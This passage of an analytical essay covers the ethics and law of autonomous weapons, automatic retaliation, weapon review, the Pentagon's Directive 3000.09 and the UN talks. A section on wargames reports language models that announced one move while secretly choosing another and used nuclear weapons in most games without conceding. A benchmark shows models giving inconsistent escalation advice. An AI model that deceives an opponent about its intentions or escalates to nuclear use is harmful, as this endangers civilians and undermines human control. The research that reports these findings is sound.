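Responsibility alone does not make someone liable to be killed. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011), McMahan also considers how much wrongful harm is likely, how much the person contributes to it, whether they have an excuse, whether others are more responsible, and how much harming them would reduce the threat. Someone whose death would achieve nothing is not liable to be killed, even if they culpably supported the war.

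This usually protects the developer and the official, because killing them would neither delete the software nor withdraw the approval. B might hope that killing the developer would frighten others into resigning, but then B would be using her to coerce them. McMahan thinks this kind of killing is harder to justify than defence, and may require the victim to be seriously culpable.

By the same reasoning, autonomy makes killing the people behind a weapon less useful once it is in the air. Killing a pilot in the middle of an attack often stops the attack. But if B kills the operator after launch, the munition goes on searching, perhaps with nobody left to abort it. On McMahan's account, the case for killing the operator therefore rests mostly on the munitions he would launch next.

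The moral case for killing the developer is stronger if she is the only person who can adapt the software to B's new camouflage and the army will use her update tomorrow. Killing her might then save many lives, and McMahan's account could permit it even where the law counts her work as general and protects her. But this does not show that the law should change. B would rarely know that she was irreplaceable, and both sides in a war usually believe they are in the right. McMahan himself defends laws of war that treat soldiers on both sides alike, because nobody can reliably tell the just from the unjust.

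Lazar, in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, objects that McMahan cannot draw the line between soldiers and civilians where he wants it. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, many civilians on the unjust side are liable. If it takes a lot, many soldiers are not, such as the large part of an aircraft carrier's crew that never takes part directly in combat. McMahan replies that the crew's work is immediately necessary for the planes to fly and that most support troops would fight if they had to, whereas an individual voter or taxpayer makes almost no difference. This reply works well for taxpayers but less well for a developer of autonomous weapons, who may contribute more to the killing than an army clerk does. Her protection then depends mainly on the fact that killing her would seldom help.

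Victims may sometimes defend themselves even against a justified attack. McMahan discusses a pilot who is justified in bombing a military facility although the bombing will kill innocent people nearby. The pilot is not liable, but those people may still shoot him down to save themselves. By analogy, a family living next to a radar vehicle could defend itself against the munition even if A's war were just. Shooting down the munition would be far easier to justify than killing the operator, because it would kill no one.

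### Sparrow's responsibility gap

All of this assumes that somebody is responsible for the threat. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody would be if the weapon were sufficiently autonomous. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does so for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners, not because of a fault in its targeting or orders.

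Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they cannot predict what a system that learns from experience will do. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not control its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody can answer for the enemy's death.

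Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, holds that people who are not morally responsible for a threat are not liable to defensive killing. If he is right, and Sparrow is right that nobody is morally responsible for the aircraft's attack, then nobody is liable to defensive killing for it, a consequence Sparrow does not discuss. A state could then give its own personnel moral protection by making its weapons more autonomous, which is hard to believe.

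The gap does not apply to the invented munition in any case. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, which sometimes misses, and that the commander is responsible for using them. A munition that searches one square for an hour with a fixed target profile is much closer to artillery than to the aircraft in his example.

There is also a good reply for more advanced weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) take up the comparison with child soldiers but draw the opposite conclusion. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. Kony is responsible for the killings they committed because he gave weapons to people who were not competent to use them. In the same way, those who deploy a machine that is not fit to make moral decisions are responsible for what it does.

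Simpson and Müller accept that there may sometimes be nobody to blame. Suppose regulators reasonably allow a malaria drug that makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. The company is responsible for the hallucinations because it knowingly sells the drug, but it has not necessarily done anything wrong. An army could likewise be responsible for a rare error by a well-tested weapon without anyone being blameworthy. Sparrow mostly asks whom a court could fairly punish, and fair punishment requires more than liability to defensive harm. On McMahan's view, for example, the pedestrian may kill the careful driver even though nobody should punish the driver.

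People may only design the weapon and decide to deploy it, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) note in *Programmed to Obey*. But the decision to deploy seems enough to make someone responsible, because whoever makes it knows that the weapon may kill the wrong people. Gaeta reaches a similar conclusion in criminal law, where an attack remains the user's act even if the weapon hits something the user never intended to hit. A conviction would still require proof of the user's state of mind. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would spread responsibility through the chain of command. That helps to hold people accountable after a strike, but it could leave each of them with too small a share to be liable to lethal force.

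Some philosophers would not require responsibility at all. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a villain pushing a man off a cliff so that he will crush someone below. She argued that the person below may kill the falling man, although he has done nothing. McMahan denies that the falling man is liable, but most people share Thomson's view. Her argument is of limited use to B, because the thing falling on B is a machine, and B needs no theory of liability to shoot it down. It also gives B no reason to kill an operator whose death would not stop the munition.

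### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

If A's soldiers are all out of reach, B may be tempted to attack people it can reach. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, Kahn (2002) wrote about American forces that could increasingly fight without endangering themselves. He argued that soldiers are morally permitted to kill one another, though most have done nothing to deserve it, because each side puts the other at risk. When one side fights in complete safety, its enemies no longer threaten it, so it loses that justification for killing them. Protecting its soldiers may also put its civilians in more danger, because enemies who want to hit back but can't reach the soldiers have an incentive to attack civilians instead.

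Kahn predicts what the weaker side will do and makes a moral claim about what the stronger side may do. The prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, a review of a book by Renic that makes a similar prediction, describes the book's argument as based "more on logic than evidence". In the 1999 war over Kosovo, the risk shifted to civilians in a different way. NATO's pilots flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, and McMahan argues that this made their bombing less accurate and killed more civilians, including Albanians. Those deaths resulted from NATO's tactics, not from a Serbian decision to retaliate against civilians.

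The weaker side also usually has lawful targets. A munition that can fly for 60 minutes has to take off within an hour's flight of its target, so the weaker side can look for the launch site. Remote operators in uniform are still soldiers, and their bases and the factory that builds the munitions are still military objectives. These may be hard to hit, which explains the temptation to attack something easier in some cases but not all. Iran, for example, struck Amazon's data centres in Gulf countries that also hosted American forces.

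Kahn's moral claim is a serious problem for the view that soldiers may kill only because they are in danger themselves. In *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, Robert Mark Simpson (2015) agrees that the usual justification fails when the weaker side poses no threat. But a threat to somebody else can also justify killing. A police marksman may shoot a man who is about to kill a hostage, even if the marksman is safe. B's radar crews may likewise endanger A's pilots or allies, though not the operator who launches munitions at them. If B's troops cannot hurt anyone, now or later, Kahn has a strong argument that A should stop killing them.

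None of this permits B to kill A's civilians. A shopkeeper in A's capital does not become more responsible for the war because A's operators have moved to a safer base. On Walzer's view, people lose their immunity through what they do, and the shopkeeper has done nothing to lose it. On McMahan's view, killing the shopkeeper could stop the munitions only by terrorising other people.

A defender of B could still argue that killing innocent people is sometimes the lesser evil. McMahan allows that it might be justified to avert a disaster, although it would wrong the victims. Walzer makes an exception for a "supreme emergency", such as the danger of a Nazi victory early in the Second World War. B would have to face a comparable danger, not merely be unable to find the launch teams, and the killing would have to offer a real prospect of averting it.

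## May retaliation itself be left to a machine?

A state under attack may want its weapons to strike back automatically, because people may react too slowly or may already be dead. Whether the law allows this depends on the kind of retaliation. During a war, an autonomous weapon may return fire at a lawful target if the strike follows the rules that apply to every attack. But a machine cannot meet the conditions for deciding on a belligerent reprisal.

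### The conditions for a reprisal

Suppose A has been sending its munitions at B's field hospitals, and B wants to make it stop by doing something that the law of war normally forbids. Customary law allows this only under strict conditions, which Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, sets out:

- The enemy must already have broken the law of war. (The ICRC adds that the violation must be serious.)
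- B must be trying to make the enemy comply, not taking revenge.
- B must have exhausted other means, such as protests.
- B must give reasonable notice and announce publicly that the act is a reprisal.
- The act must be proportionate to the violation.
- B's government must authorise it.
- B must stop once the enemy complies.

In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the rebel Serbs in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and wounded more than 200. He said he was retaliating for a Croatian offensive. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that defence in 2007. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the tribunal held that a reprisal requires a formal warning that has failed and a decision "at the highest political or military level". In its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, the tribunal had expressly ruled out decisions by local commanders.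 According to the ICRC's study of customary law, there is no right of reprisal in civil wars.

### What a reprisal may not hit

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against the wounded, medical staff, prisoners of war and civilians in occupied territory. Additional Protocol I extends the ban to all other civilians and to civilian objects, historic monuments, works of art, places of worship and the natural environment. It also covers dams, dykes, nuclear power stations, and food, crops, drinking water and other things that civilians need to survive.

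That leaves enemy forces and other military objectives, which B may attack anyway. As Moir explains, a reprisal under the protocol can therefore only consist of using a normally unlawful weapon or method against them. Even then, B could not use chemical weapons, which states have banned under all circumstances.

Some states dispute or qualify these protections. The United States, which never joined the protocol, argues that the ban on reprisals against civilians removes a threat that deters attacks on them. Britain joined but reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the protocol forbids. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations. Germany and Italy said they would react to serious and systematic violations with "all means admissible under international law". Moir points out that this wording settles little, because a reprisal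 that international law forbids is not an admissible means.

Authorities also disagree about whether the ban binds states that have not accepted it by treaty. The Yugoslavia tribunal said it does, but the British military manual calls the tribunal's reasoning unconvincing. The ICRC's legal casebook describes reprisals against civilians as "always prohibited", while the ICRC's study of customary law is more cautious about civilians in enemy territory. Moir concludes that a customary ban probably exists but may not bind Britain and the United States, because both have consistently objected to it. Moir's conclusion seems fair, since 174 states have joined the protocol and only a handful have tried to qualify the ban.

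### Why the decision needs a person

The clearest obstacle to an automatic reprisal is the requirement that reprisals be decided at the highest level. If a local commander may not order one, B can hardly give that power to the commander's software. This is a small inference from the judgments, which do not discuss machines.

A machine would also have to establish that the enemy broke the law. Its sensors might register that a munition hit a hospital, but whether that was a violation depends on what A's commanders knew and what they were aiming at, which even human observers often cannot tell from outside. Retaliation must also be a last resort, which takes time because B must first protest, warn A and wait to see whether it stops. Proportionality may require B to compare a burnt hospital with the use of a forbidden weapon against troops, and there is no common scale on which software could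 measure the two. The duty to stop retaliating once A complies is easier to automate, at least if someone tells the machine that A is complying.

B's cabinet could not avoid the problem by deciding in advance that the next attack on a hospital will trigger a particular reprisal, because there would not yet be a violation to investigate or a warning for A to ignore. It may threaten a reprisal beforehand, and the threat could serve as the required notice, but somebody must still check after the attack that the conditions are met. The British reservation likewise requires a decision "at the highest level of government" after A has disregarded a formal warning. Once a government has made that decision, an autonomous weapon could carry it out.

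### A ship's gun, an artillery radar and Perimeter

Return fire needs no cabinet decision, because shooting at an incoming missile or an enemy gun is an ordinary attack. How much return fire a state can safely automate depends on what triggers the response and what it hits.

| System | Trigger | What it hits | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | A fast object heading for the ship | The incoming object | Before the attack, by switching on automatic mode; the crew can also make it hold fire |
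| Counter-battery fire | A shell whose path a radar traces back to its origin | The place the shell came from | Usually after the radar has found the origin and before the guns fire |
| Soviet Perimeter system | Signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership | The attacking country | Leaders switch it on in a crisis; duty officers then decide whether to launch |

The case for automation is strongest for the close-in gun, because a missile may be seconds away and the gun fires at the missile rather than at whoever launched it. The gun can still make mistakes. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the automatic gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*.

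Counter-battery fire also has to be quick, because artillery crews move soon after shooting. But it hits a place on land, and the radar does not show whether the enemy fired from an empty field or a school playground. Someone has to check that before the guns fire back. Similarly, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire by itself.

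Perimeter was meant to guarantee a nuclear counterstrike even if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders. Accounts differ, but in the most detailed ones, from former Soviet officers, the system did not launch the missiles by itself. If its sensors registered nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

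Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, needs more autonomy because communication under water is difficult. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the drone would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h, evade defences by itself and strike the American coast, presumably after an attack had destroyed the Kremlin. People would still decide whether to launch it, but they might be unable to call it back.

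A serious argument for automatic nuclear retaliation is that an enemy has less reason to try to kill the leadership if it knows that doing so will not prevent a counterstrike. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible precisely because it reduces human control. Leaders who trust such a system may also feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. But reduced human control is dangerous when the warning is false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

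According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### When only a machine has been hit

Automatic retaliation may also kill people in response to an attack that killed nobody. The political scientist Heather Roff, whose argument Phillips discusses, holds that destroying unmanned weapons is little more than property damage, which does not justify lethal force. Roff adds that fighting with autonomous weapons would embitter the enemy and start an arms race, and that this harm would outweigh the good of defending territory. Phillips replies that a state may count its territory among the things it is defending, and that any imbalance between two armies can cause resentment.

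Phillips is right about the territory, but the difference between a lost drone and a lost crew still matters when a state decides how to respond. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off air strikes ten minutes beforehand because they would have killed an estimated 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A system that retaliates for every loss would not have called off the strikes. The difference matters less legally during a war, when soldiers are lawful targets anyway.

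### The "attack-aggressor" rule

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed software that would let an autonomous weapon decide whether to return fire. The weapon turns what its sensors detect into a "codified key", a data record with the time, the target's characteristics and labels such as hostile, neutral, combatant or non-combatant. The key then activates one of 14 rules. One rule blocks attacks that the laws of war forbid, and another passes the decision to a human operator. Under the "attack-aggressor" rule, the weapon responds to hostile action by attacking "the originating aggressor or their supporting structures".

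Musandu does not define "supporting structures", so the term could cover both the launcher's ammunition store and the power station that supplies the town around it. Supporting an attack in some way does not make an object a military objective, and a weapon can't work out from the path of a shell what a building contributes to the enemy's operations.

Musandu includes a safeguard. If a key activates more than one rule, the system registers a "key clash" and waits for another key. So if the software recognises both that a building supports the attacker and that the law forbids hitting it, the weapon does not fire. This works only if the software recognises the legal prohibition. Musandu also expects "induced attacks", in which tampering or deception makes the weapon fire when it should not.

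Suppose B installs this software on armed drones that guard its border with A. The rule could go wrong in at least three ways.

- False origin: an armed group drives into A, fires a rocket at B from beside a farmhouse and leaves. The drone correctly calculates where the rocket came from and attacks the farm.
- Decoy: A flies a cheap target drone that looks on radar like an attacking munition. B's drone strikes the launch point, which A has placed next to a clinic in the hope of a propaganda victory.
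- Malfunction: a faulty sensor reports an explosion that never happened, and B's drone attacks the nearest military post in A.

Waiting for another key helps most with a brief malfunction, because the next reading may contradict the first. Another of Musandu's rules stops the attack if the software detects a fault. Neither safeguard helps much against a good decoy or a false origin, because every sensor is working and all the readings agree. The error is in concluding that whoever controls the launch site made the attack. Musandu leaves military necessity and the overall proportionality of an operation to the people who deploy the weapon, but they would have to judge both before knowing what will provoke the retaliation.

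The Pentagon's 2012 directive was more cautious. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, it required a weapon to stop or request further input from its operators if it could not complete an attack as they intended. An unexpected attack from an unclear source would be a good occasion for such a request.

### When two systems answer each other

Mistakes become more dangerous when both sides automate their return fire. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of "flash wars" and of inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous weapons.

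Suppose a sensor fault makes A's system fire one munition at B. For every incoming munition, each side's system fires two back at the launch site, and each reply takes 30 seconds. B fires two after 30 seconds, A fires four after a minute, and the *n*th reply contains 2ⁿ munitions. The table shows how many munitions the two sides would fire in the first five minutes under different rules, if neither ran out of munitions.

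| Change to the rules | Munitions fired in five minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 2,047 |
| Each reply takes two minutes | 7 |
| One munition in reply to each one, not two | 11 |
| No reply to fewer than three incoming munitions | 1 |
| An officer in B must approve each reply, and refuses the first | 1 |

Real stocks would run out long before that. If each side had 200 munitions, A would fire its last ones after four minutes, but by then the two sides would have launched several hundred because of one faulty sensor.

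A delay slows the exchange without ending it, so it helps only if people use the time to find out what happened and stop it. A threshold prevents retaliation for small accidents, but it fails if the first mistaken salvo is large. It also tells an enemy who discovers it how much they can fire without provoking a reply. Answering one for one keeps the exchange from growing, but it continues until somebody intervenes.

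Requiring a human decision can end the chain of retaliation after the first shot, even if only one side does so, but the person must really judge the situation. The American delegation in Geneva said, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement. Such an officer would only delay each reply by a few seconds.

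The simplest way to avoid the chain is to limit what the machine may hit. If both systems only shot down incoming munitions, B's system would fire only at the munition A had launched by mistake, and A's system would have nothing to respond to. B would lose some protection, since A's launchers would survive until an officer approved a strike on them. In most cases that loss is acceptable, because only the incoming munition leaves no time for a human decision.

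### What the wargames found

RAND studied these risks in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), using a wargame about a conventional conflict in which human players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The study was exploratory, so it shows that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

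More recent studies have used language models as the players. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose a concession.

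Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and only the affected player knew. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had intensified a nuclear move that was already extreme. Deadlines also seemed to make nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

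In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a game in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute and the AI players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version had only a few runs, so the analysts could not tell whether the players' goals or their freedom to write moves explained the difference from Payne's results. They also warn that repeating a game many times with the same model will not reveal that model's bias.

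Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers in favour of threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across the models. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. This inconsistency is a strong reason not to let such a model decide on retaliation, because its answer could change from restraint to a nuclear threat when the same question is asked again.

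Little of this applies to the weapons that armies have now. A ship's gun follows fixed rules about speed and course, which take no account of reputation or deadlines. The language-model studies are more relevant to software that advises commanders on how to respond. The accidents in Payne's games do resemble real malfunctions, in that B cannot tell from the outside whether A's strike was intended. But Payne chose how often accidents happened and how bad they were, so the games cannot show how often a real malfunction would lead to war. RAND's game is closer to the problem of automatic return fire, though its players were people deciding how much autonomy to allow. An army could learn more by running its own control software against a simulated opponent, with realistic delays and sensor faults, but it would still have to guess how the enemy's software would respond.

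## Must an autonomous weapon be built so that it can be stopped?

Apart from some rules on mines and torpedoes, no treaty in force expressly requires a weapon to have an off switch. The closest general rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" that it would break the rules on targets or civilian harm. Governments agreed on this wording in 1977, with aircrews and gunners in mind. It is disputed what the rule requires once a weapon has been launched and nobody can reach it.

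### Two readings of Article 57

Suppose the hypothetical munition has been searching its square for 25 minutes when a scout reports that a bus full of passengers has broken down beside the only radar vehicle there. If the radio link works, the operator must abort. If the enemy is jamming the link, the munition may dive anyway. Has A then broken the law?

On a strict reading, A has breached the duty to cancel, because that duty lasts until impact and A should not have launched a weapon it might be unable to call off. The wording of Article 57 gives this reading some support. It addresses its planning duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the clause on cancelling names nobody and requires that the attack stop. The duty would also be worth little if an attacker could escape it by choosing a weapon that cannot be called off.

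On a narrower reading, the duty binds only people who are still able to act. A pilot who sees the bus must break off the attack, but a gunner does nothing wrong by failing to recall a shell already in the air. Armies have long used shells and unguided bombs that nobody can stop once they are released, and governments do not regard them as unlawful for that reason. The ICRC's study of customary law phrases the rule as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack, which suggests that it does not require the impossible.

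The narrower reading fits existing practice better, but the comparison with a shell is imperfect. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, while an hour's search leaves plenty of time for a bus to arrive. The narrower reading also seems to favour an army that doesn't watch, since nothing can then become apparent to it.

The duty of precaution closes much of this gap, because it also covers the choice of weapons and methods. If A has two versions of the munition, equally useful for the task, and only one has an abort link, A would find it hard to justify sending the other into a square where buses run. If jamming makes the link useless, A can shorten the search to ten minutes or choose a square with no civilians in it. So the law probably requires either a way to stop the weapon or conditions in which nobody should need to stop it. This is an inference from the general rules, and a government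 that prefers the strict reading could reject it.

The dispute has practical consequences because jamming is common on the battlefield. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Almost any launch of such a weapon without a working link would be unlawful on the strict reading, while on the narrower one its legality would depend on where Russia sends the weapon, for how long, and what else is there.

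A link alone would not be enough either, because the operator may not have time to notice the bus during the dive. The munition could also pull up when its sensors detect something that doesn't fit the target profile, and an army that can build in this check probably should. But the radar vehicle still fits the profile with a bus beside it, so the check would not save the passengers.

### What a legal review can demand

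Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This review covers the weapon's normal and expected use, not every conceivable misuse.

A review can end in a refusal or in an approval with conditions. For the munition, the lawyers could ask how often the recognition software mistakes other trucks for military radars, and what happens when the link fails. They could then approve it only for searches under 20 minutes, or only for areas without civilian traffic. They can't insist on an abort link merely because it would be prudent, since their task is to apply the law. Without one, the munition would fail the review on the strict reading of Article 57, but could pass with limits on its use on the narrower reading.

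Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews, and no outside body checks them. A review also happens long before anyone knows which area the munition will search, so the commander has to make a fresh judgement at each launch.

Software updates may also make a weapon different from the one the lawyers examined. The US Department of Defense requires legal reviews both when it buys an autonomous weapon and when it modifies one. Its senior officials must also approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved before. A patch that lets the munition recognise the same radar vehicles under netting might not require new approval, but one that adds fuel trucks to the target profile probably would, although the meaning of "substantially" is open to dispute.

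### Limits in the American directive

Directive 3000.09 deals with stopping more directly than either article. The 2023 edition requires designers and testers to provide sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get input from an operator, as the 2012 edition already required.

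The invented munition is limited to its hour of flight and its assigned square. If a strong wind pushes it out of the square while it is pursuing a vehicle, it has to break off or request operator input. If the link is dead, it has to break off. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a commander could in principle intend a week-long search of a whole province.

Limits of time and area may also fail to capture what the commander meant. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may attack them one by one, even within its assigned area. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If the commander meant to hit only that formation, the better reading of the directive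 is that the swarm should stop or ask.

None of this requires a person to be able to interrupt every attack. The controls must give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions, but the directive does not expressly require those procedures to work after launch. Only the operator-supervised category is defined as including a person who can end an engagement under way. A munition without a communications link could therefore meet the directive's rule on time and area if it reliably stops at its limits.

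Enemies will try to defeat those limits, so the directive also requires hardware and software to have anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity suited to the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could cause. Testers must assume an enemy who adapts. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and hostile code in the supply chain as well as ordinary malfunctions. But the directive adds that minimising failures doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so the Pentagon accepts some chance of an unintended attack in return for a weapon that works.

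### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The US Department of Defense issued the first edition in November 2012. Much of the wording remains, but several of the changes affect how a weapon stops and who checks that it can stop.

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not attack targets that no operator selected | No separate rule |
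| Aim of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Correcting faults | No rule on speed | Officials must verify that the system can be reprogrammed fast enough |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior approval | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms, if they don't target people | Those protecting such bases and platforms, or uncrewed vehicles and vessels, if they target only materiel |
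| Urgent waiver of senior approval | Could not cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

The lack of a rule on lost communications is probably less serious than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets an operator has selected, whether or not its radio works. If designers intend it to choose targets itself when the link fails, it has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 edition requires senior approval unless another exemption applies. But the old rule stated plainly what engineers had to build, and now they have to work it out from the definitions.

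The change to the waiver is also smaller than it appears. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the approval by senior officials and the checks that go with it. But the military services' duty to conduct legal reviews and the rule on time and area appear elsewhere in the directive, in provisions the waiver does not mention. Both would still apply under a waiver, though senior officials would no longer verify compliance.

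Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the new edition was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the official account, emphasises that commanders and operators must still use the weapons with appropriate care and under the law of war. The new geographic limit seems the most useful change, because a munition can do a lot of damage in the wrong place within its time limit.

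### The attempt to rewrite it in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the president ordered an annual review of the directive, which CSIS notes is its first fixed revision cycle. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what would reduce the risks if a new edition sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). He argued that the existing directive ensures that weapons "are geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The revision was still pending in late July, and no report of a new edition has appeared since the September deadline.

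The White House memorandum gives some idea of what a new edition might contain. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. So the armed forces should be able to stop the munition, but its manufacturer should not have a secret off switch. This rule is sensible, since an enemy could steal the manufacturer's switch. The rule also means that a company with doubts about how an army uses its weapon would have to raise them before delivery.

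Congress may go further than the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, have fail-safes that enable manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

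The Senate wording is closer to a general duty to build stoppable weapons than anything in the directive. It could be hard to apply to a munition that flies beyond radio range, unless an automatic cut-off counts as a method of termination. Enforcement is also a problem, because the bill would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, while the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

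### The "governable" principle and the 2023 declaration

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to AI in autonomous weapons. The "governable" principle requires the Pentagon to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show "unintended behavior".

This principle demands more than the rule on time and area, because a weapon can go wrong while staying within those limits. But it doesn't cover every case in which an attack ought to stop. When the munition dives at the radar vehicle beside the broken-down bus, it is doing what its designers intended, even though the situation has changed. Article 57 covers that case, at least while somebody can still act. The principle also applies only to AI, so a simple seeker that homes in on radar signals may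 fall outside it.

The United States promoted the idea internationally in 2023 with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. They agree that military AI should have appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. The declaration doesn't specify who should have that ability or how quickly it must work.

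The texts with the clearest requirements on stopping a weapon have the least legal force. Neither the principle nor the declaration is a rule of international law, and the declaration is expressly non-binding. The directive and the principle bind the Pentagon's own organisations, including the military services and commands, but the department can change them without asking other countries. They apply to a manufacturer only through its contracts. Articles 36 and 57 bind the states that joined the protocol, and the duty to cancel an attack binds other states as customary law.

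### The talks in Geneva

The Geneva talks could eventually change that. In its 2023 report, the group of government experts recommended that states limit, when necessary, the types of targets an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The December 2025 draft also covered deactivation, but delegates kept negotiating until September 2026, so the final wording may differ. The report only makes recommendations, so a state can ignore it without breaking a treaty.

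Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The conference instead agreed to two more years of work to "elaborate" an accord that may or may not be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

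The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language, and advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia. Russia has long maintained that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary. The United States has also preferred existing law, along with voluntary commitments. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. In 2016 its delegation said the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

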